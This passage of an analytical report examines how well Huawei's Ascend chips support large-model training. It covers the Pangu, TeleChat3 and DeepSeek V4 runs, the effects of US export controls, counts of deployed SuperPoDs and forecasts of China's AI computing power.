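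The throughput figures support the overall improvement from 18.9 to 30.0, a factor of 1.59. Training speed rose from 0.61 million tokens per second on 4,000 chips to 1.46 million on 6,000. This is an increase from about 153 to 243 tokens per second per chip, a factor of 1.60.

The absolute level of utilisation is less certain. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, 243 tokens per second is 57 TFLOPS per chip. If that were 30% of the peak, the peak would be 190 TFLOPS, less than the 2019 chip's 256. Huawei probably also counts the arithmetic for attention's comparisons between tokens, which the usual definition of utilisation allows and which can raise the total by half when sequences are long. Without it, utilisation would be nearer 15 to 20%, so the 30% is not comparable with figures that exclude this arithmetic.

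### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had adapted one of its smaller models, the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. The group compared how widely the attention weights vary from layer to layer in different models, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between these two. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu Pro MoE, denied that it had made the model by further training another company's model. The lab said it had used some open-source code and had followed the licence terms.

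The correlation is suggestive but indirect evidence, since models with similar designs and training methods may develop similar statistics. Adapting Qwen would still have required training on Huawei's hardware. But that training would have started from an existing model, so Pangu Pro MoE would be weaker evidence than Pangu Ultra of what Ascend chips can do.

### China Telecom's TeleChat3

How well other developers can use Ascend chips, compared with Huawei, depends on the task. Pre-training builds a model from trillions of tokens and is by far the largest part of the work. Post-training adjusts the resulting model with a much smaller set of chosen examples. Inference, or running the model, needs no gradients or optimiser state, so it uses much less memory.

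The best-documented case of pre-training outside Huawei is TeleChat3-MoE, from the state-owned operator China Telecom. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* that they trained the whole series on Ascend chips. The models have 105 billion, 438 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and the largest ran on 8,192 devices. The report cites a Huawei document on the Ascend 910B and the Atlas 900 training cluster for its hardware, a more direct link to the product line than any of the Pangu reports provide. Many of the report's authors work for Huawei, so it is not fully independent evidence.

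Much of the report is about problems that had little to do with the chips' peak speed:

- Before the main run, the training error developed differently on Ascend than on another hardware platform. The first forward pass matched but the updates did not. Engineers traced the difference to the way one framework applied weight decay, a routine correction that keeps parameters small.
- The chips have a power-saving mode that lowers their clock speed when operations are very short. Mixtures of experts involve many short operations, so chips slowed down in the middle of training. A firmware change raised throughput by 25 to 30% on 4,096 devices.
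- Monitoring software and other processes competed with training for the host processors. Isolating them gained another 10 to 15% in large configurations.

Liu and colleagues give no utilisation figure, but their timings allow a rough estimate. Each training step of the 438-billion-parameter model processed 16,384 sequences in 40 seconds on 4,096 devices. The published layer sizes imply about 24 billion active parameters. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, each device did about 59 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic, almost the same as the 57 for Pangu Ultra MoE. Longer sequences would raise the estimate proportionally. China Telecom, whose team included Huawei engineers, therefore seems to have matched Huawei's own results.

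China Telecom used MindSpore, as the teams behind PanGu-α and PanGu-Σ had. Huawei switched to Megatron, an open-source framework from Nvidia, for both of its 2025 models, with an add-on called MindSpeed that adapts it to Ascend. The switch makes it easier to reuse methods other laboratories developed on Nvidia chips, but engineers still have to write fast Ascend versions of the underlying operations.

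### DeepSeek's difficulties and the V4 post-training run

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* refers to reports from August 2025 that DeepSeek had not completed a single successful training run on Ascend for its planned R2 model, even with Huawei engineers on site. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN, the software layer equivalent to Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The reported problems are believable because the Pangu and TeleChat3 teams spent most of their effort on similar ones.

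When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, Huawei announced that all its Ascend SuperPoDs supported them, according to EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced*. DeepSeek is unlikely to have pre-trained the larger version, V4-Pro, on Ascend chips, although Tom's Hardware describes it as built around Ascend from the outset. The newsletter Zero Future Tech, in *DeepSeek V4*, notes that DeepSeek's paper does not state the pre-training hardware, and considers it almost certain to have been Nvidia's. DeepSeek documented validation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and the newsletter lists the verified Ascend results under inference.

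Inference needs far less memory than training. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to running the model on Ascend, a compressed version fits on two servers with about 2 TB of accelerator memory in total. Training all 1.6 trillion parameters takes 25.6 TB at 16 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results.

In June 2026 the Shenzhen city government announced that Huawei and three local research institutions had post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating every parameter. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* notes that DeepSeek was not involved. Tom's Hardware dismissed the claim because the announcement gave no benchmarks, training duration or measure of efficiency.

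*SLAI T-Rex*, a technical report published in July 2026, answered part of that objection. In it, a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, one of the institutions in the project, describes post-training V4-Pro on the CloudMatrix384, Huawei's cloud version of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. Utilisation rose from 11.67% with the publicly available software to 34.22%. The training raised the model's average score on a set of planning and optimisation problems from 70.2% to 77.3%.

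The team's measurements from before the improvements are relevant to two of DeepSeek's reported complaints. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, but the exchange of tokens between experts accounted for only about a seventh of that, so UnifiedBus had largely removed the bottleneck it was designed to address. Most of the remaining communication time came from splitting matrices and layers across many chips, which the team had to do because each die has only 64 GB of memory.

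Software gaps remained. V4 uses a new form of attention that uses only selected earlier tokens. Computing its gradients took 17% of all computing time, though the arithmetic units involved were busy for less than a tenth of that time. Ordinary matrix multiplication, which engineers had optimised long ago, kept the matrix units on the same chips 85 to 95% busy. The team built an AI agent to rewrite the slow operations for Ascend. Any developer with a new model design is likely to face similar work, whereas developers using Nvidia hardware can start from a large body of public code.

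None of this shows that the A3 can pre-train a model like V4-Pro. The supervised part of the institute's training data contained 10,000 examples, while DeepSeek pre-trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens. Pre-training a model with 49 billion active parameters on that many tokens takes about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Huawei reports for Pangu Ultra. A large Ascend cluster could therefore do this much computation. At 34% utilisation, 1,000 Ascend 910Cs would take about 13 months and 8,000 would take about 50 days, provided that the software stayed stable and efficient at that scale.

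## What the clusters show about US export controls and forecasts of China's computing power

How much training Chinese developers can do on Ascend depends on how many chips Huawei can get, and US export controls have restricted its supply since 2019. Huawei's own deployment figures imply a stock of computing power that is large for China but only a few percent of what American companies have. The figures don't show how much Huawei could build without the foreign parts it stockpiled.

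### How the controls reach Ascend chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) took effect on 16 May 2019 and covered Huawei and 68 affiliates, including its chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon. Anyone sending them goods subject to US export rules now needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Chips made in Taiwan mostly fell outside those rules, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could keep making the Ascend 910 for the first Atlas 900.

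BIS (2020) began to close that gap in May 2020 with a control on certain foreign-made products bound for Huawei. A broader version, BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), took effect on 17 August. It requires a licence for products made abroad with certain US technology or equipment if Huawei is a party to the sale or the product will go into something Huawei makes or orders. The rule covers both finished and unfinished wafers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Commerce tightens export control rules*. TSMC relies on American equipment, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September.

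Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but it also still got dies from TSMC indirectly. In 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC had been making matching dies for Sophgo, another Chinese company, and then stopped supplying it.

SMIC also has trouble getting equipment. BIS has been tightening controls on chipmaking tools since October 2022, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The most important tool SMIC lacks is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. EUV can print a chip's finest features in one exposure. With older machines, SMIC needs several exposures to print the same pattern, and each extra one raises the cost and the risk of ruining the die. TrendForce's *Huawei to Show Atlas 950 SuperPoD Overseas for First Time*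 cites sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei who expect the latest Ascend chips to use N+3, an improved version of SMIC's most advanced process.

BIS did not restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory to China until December 2024, after Huawei had already built up a large stock. Huawei has since announced two memories of its own for the Ascend 950 generation. Xu assigned the cheaper one to the 950PR, a version for recommendation systems and the first stage of inference. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, a research firm's review of the launch event, lists that chip's memory bandwidth as 1.6 TB per second. The older 910C has 3.2 TB per second, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). Slower memory suits work that needs little bandwidth, but using it would also save scarce fast memory for training chips.

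Nobody outside Huawei seems to know who makes this memory. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own. The word "proprietary" may therefore refer more to the design or packaging than to who made the memory dies.

### Controls that act on demand

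Other measures affect who will buy Ascend chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on 13 May 2025, warned companies everywhere that using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could break US law. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Someone probably designed the chip with American software or made it with equipment derived from American technology.
2. Sending the design to the factory, and the finished chip back, therefore probably required a licence.
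3. If nobody obtained one, anyone who knowingly buys, uses or services the chip is dealing in goods involved in a violation.

The United States can do little to enforce this inside China. The warning matters more to foreign customers and to Chinese companies with business abroad. Forrester cautioned that Huawei's platform could become a compliance problem for international firms. The Ascend 950 is not on BIS's list, but the list only gives examples, and the guidance covers any Chinese chip above the performance threshold for controlled chips.

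The newest control probably helps Huawei sell chips. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia hardware in data centres outside China. Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for advanced chips used to supply these companies with significant computing power. Data centres already supplying them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing limits on shipments.

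Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is peak speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Companies that lose access to larger clusters abroad will have to find chips at home, where Huawei is the biggest supplier.

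The same rule tightens manufacturing controls. Chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS has removed some of the ways to do so when the chip's designer is based in a restricted country. This should make it harder to repeat what happened with Sophgo.

The US has also loosened some controls. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a data-centre vendor's summary. The conditions include a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, about a quarter higher than the 910C's, so any H200s that reach China compete directly with the A3.

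### How many chips Huawei has deployed

Huawei has given three counts of deployed A3 SuperPoDs: more than 300 in September 2025 (Xu), more than 750 at the July 2026 exhibition (陶), and more than 1,000 at its September 2026 event (TechNode). In the table, each SuperPoD is assumed to have the full 384 chips and 300 PFLOPS, and an H100 is assumed to have a peak of 989 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

| Date | A3 SuperPoDs | Ascend 910Cs | H100 equivalents |
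|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 300 | 115,000 | 91,000 |
| July 2026 | 750 | 288,000 | 227,000 |
| September 2026 | 1,000 | 384,000 | 303,000 |

These totals could be too high or too low. Some customers may have bought partly filled systems, since 384 chips is the maximum, but the counts leave out 910Cs in ordinary servers, all the older 910Bs and the new Ascend 950s. The pace is also a little odd, rising from about 45 SuperPoDs a month between the first two counts to about 125 between the last two. Deliveries may have sped up that much, or Huawei may have counted only systems "in commercial use" in July and all deployed systems in September.

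Outside estimates of production vary more than the deployment counts. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. The 700 SuperPoDs added between September 2025 and September 2026 would hold about 269,000 chips, well below the 600,000 Bloomberg reported, though the periods differ and some 910Cs go into other products.

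Part of the disagreement is about units. A 910C has two dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips, and an estimate that doesn't specify dies or finished chips can be off by a factor of two. Yield, the share of dies that work, matters about as much. Suppose a wafer holds 80 dies. A 40% yield gives 32 working dies, enough for 16 chips, and a 20% yield gives enough for eight. The 384,000 chips in the table would then take 24,000 wafers at the higher yield or 48,000 at the lower. Each finished chip also needs eight stacks of HBM, so an estimate based on wafers alone will be too high if HBM runs out first.

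The estimates differ most in whether they include dies that TSMC made. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had produced 2.9 million Ascend dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, and that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. The SuperPoDs deployed so far would need about 770,000 dies and 3.1 million stacks, or 37% of the dies available for 910Cs and 24% of the stockpiled memory.

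If those estimates are roughly right, every A3 in use could have been built with TSMC dies and foreign memory. That is unlikely, because SMIC has certainly made Ascend dies too, but the possibility makes a count of 1,000 SuperPoDs very weak evidence of what China can manufacture by itself. The Ascend 950 is a much better test because Huawei designed it after losing direct access to TSMC, and it cannot use the old stock of dies.

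The American total is far larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated around the end of 2025 that companies worldwide had acquired more than 15 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power, most of it held by American companies. Huawei's 1,000 SuperPoDs come to 2% of that, and this overstates Huawei's share because its count is from nine months later.

### From chips to training runs

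The amount of computation a cluster can put into a model is its peak speed multiplied by utilisation and time. For a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD running for 90 days at 30% utilisation, that is:

8 × 10^18 FLOPS × 0.30 × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 1.7 times the computation used to train Pangu Ultra and half of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. The result is proportional to each input, so errors in the inputs multiply. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which is for a different machine.

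| Case | Computation |
|---|---|
| Full Atlas 950, 30% utilisation, 90 days | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Utilisation of 50% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Utilisation of 15% | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 40 days | 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All arithmetic at 16 bits, at half the speed | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Commercial version with 1,024 chips | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One Atlas 900 A3 (BF16) | 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

Pangu Ultra reached 52% utilisation and the mixture-of-experts model probably 15 to 20% by the stricter definition, so the utilisation range is realistic. But both figures come from 16-bit hardware, and 30% of an FP8 peak is harder to reach because some steps usually stay at higher precision. If a fraction f of the arithmetic runs at half speed, the effective peak is 8/(1 + f) EFLOPS, or 6.7 EFLOPS when f is 20%.

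Replacing the announced machine with the one on sale causes by far the largest drop. A commercial Atlas 950 SuperPoD would take about 14 months to train Pangu Ultra and about four years to train Llama 3.1. Customers can join several SuperPoDs, and about 16 could train the Llama model in 90 days if utilisation held up across the slower network between them. The commercial version's FP8 speed equals that of about 520 H100s. That is better than the A3's 303, but each Ascend 950 is only half as fast at FP8 as an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022.

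Who owns the computing power matters as much as the total. Xu said in 2025 that the first 300 A3s served over 20 customers, an average of about 15 each. Fifteen A3s running for 90 days at 30% utilisation do about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the amount used to train Pangu Ultra. Some customers surely have many more, but a typical Ascend customer has far less computing power than it would need to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Matching that in 90 days would take more than 700 A3s, or most of those Huawei has deployed, all working on one model.

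### How forecasts treat Chinese chips

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put China's share of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 at about 12%. That share included smuggled chips, older chips that China could buy legally, and domestic chips about three years behind the frontier. The 910C fits the description of the domestic chips fairly well, since it entered mass production in 2025 with about 80% of an H100's speed.

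The deployment counts suggest that domestic chips are the smaller part of the 12%. Twelve percent of Epoch AI's 15 million H100 equivalents is 1.8 million, and 1,000 A3s would supply a sixth of that. Other Ascend products and other Chinese chipmakers supply more, but a large remainder would have to be Nvidia hardware in China. The 12% does not include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A forecast of how much computing power Chinese laboratories can use in 2027 therefore depends heavily on smuggling, H200 licences and enforcement of the remote-access rule, probably more than on whether the Ascend 960 arrives on time.

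In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that the combined computing power of Huawei's annual output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei can increase its output every year and still fall further behind. The AI Futures Project forecast that the world's stock of computing power would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each yearly release, so it would also have to make more chips each year to keep its share.

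Huawei could beat these forecasts if SMIC's yields and its memory supply both improved quickly. As of September 2026, Huawei was still short of chips. Peddie (2026) writes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company openly admitted supply could not keep up with demand.

### The dispute over what the clusters prove

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors and lost Nvidia much of its Chinese market. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Forrester similarly claims that the constraints prompted Huawei to innovate at every level from chips to networking, and reports that Xu said Huawei had to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete.

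Sales forecasts fit this view. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI servers, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* cites analysts who expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. But Huawei could hold most of the market even if buyers get far fewer chips than they want.

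McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from Huawei's record, arguing that its chips are too weak and too few to replace Nvidia's, so the controls are working and should stay. Xu's own assessment supports the point about the chips. Xu told customers in 2024, and repeated in 2025, that mainland China "will lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time". Huawei tries to compensate by using more chips per system, which takes more electricity, but China can probably supply it.

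UnifiedBus can make weak chips more useful, but it can't increase the number of chips available, and Huawei's clusters use more of the dies and memory stacks it is shortest of. An Atlas 900 A3 has 768 dies and 3,072 memory stacks for 300 PFLOPS, while Nvidia's GB200 rack has 144 dies and 576 stacks for 180 PFLOPS. Huawei therefore needs about 3.2 times as many of both for the same peak speed.

Defenders of Huang's position can reply that this describes 2026, and that the real harm from the controls will come later, when Chinese factories have had years of guaranteed demand to learn from. That argument is reasonable, and current output can't disprove it. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since controls could hold back China's computing power for a decade and still leave the country with a stronger chip industry.

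It is also hard to tell how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused. Huawei launched its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018, before the US added it to the Entity List, and Beijing has pushed for self-reliance in semiconductors for its own reasons. The H200 policy is a partial test. If Chinese companies buy as many H200s as they can and Ascend orders fall, the controls were protecting Huawei's market. If Beijing discourages the purchases, Huawei would probably have had a protected market even without the controls.

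Taking apart an Ascend 950DT to see who made its dies and memory could provide more direct evidence. BIS's 2025 guidance exempts buying a Chinese chip solely for such testing. Domestic memory in large numbers of chips would support the view that the controls have created a rival supply chain, while foreign memory from before the ban would mean that Huawei is still using its stockpile. Deployment counts for 2027 would also help if Huawei broke them down by chip generation, because several hundred thousand 950s and 960s in a year would be difficult to explain with old stock.
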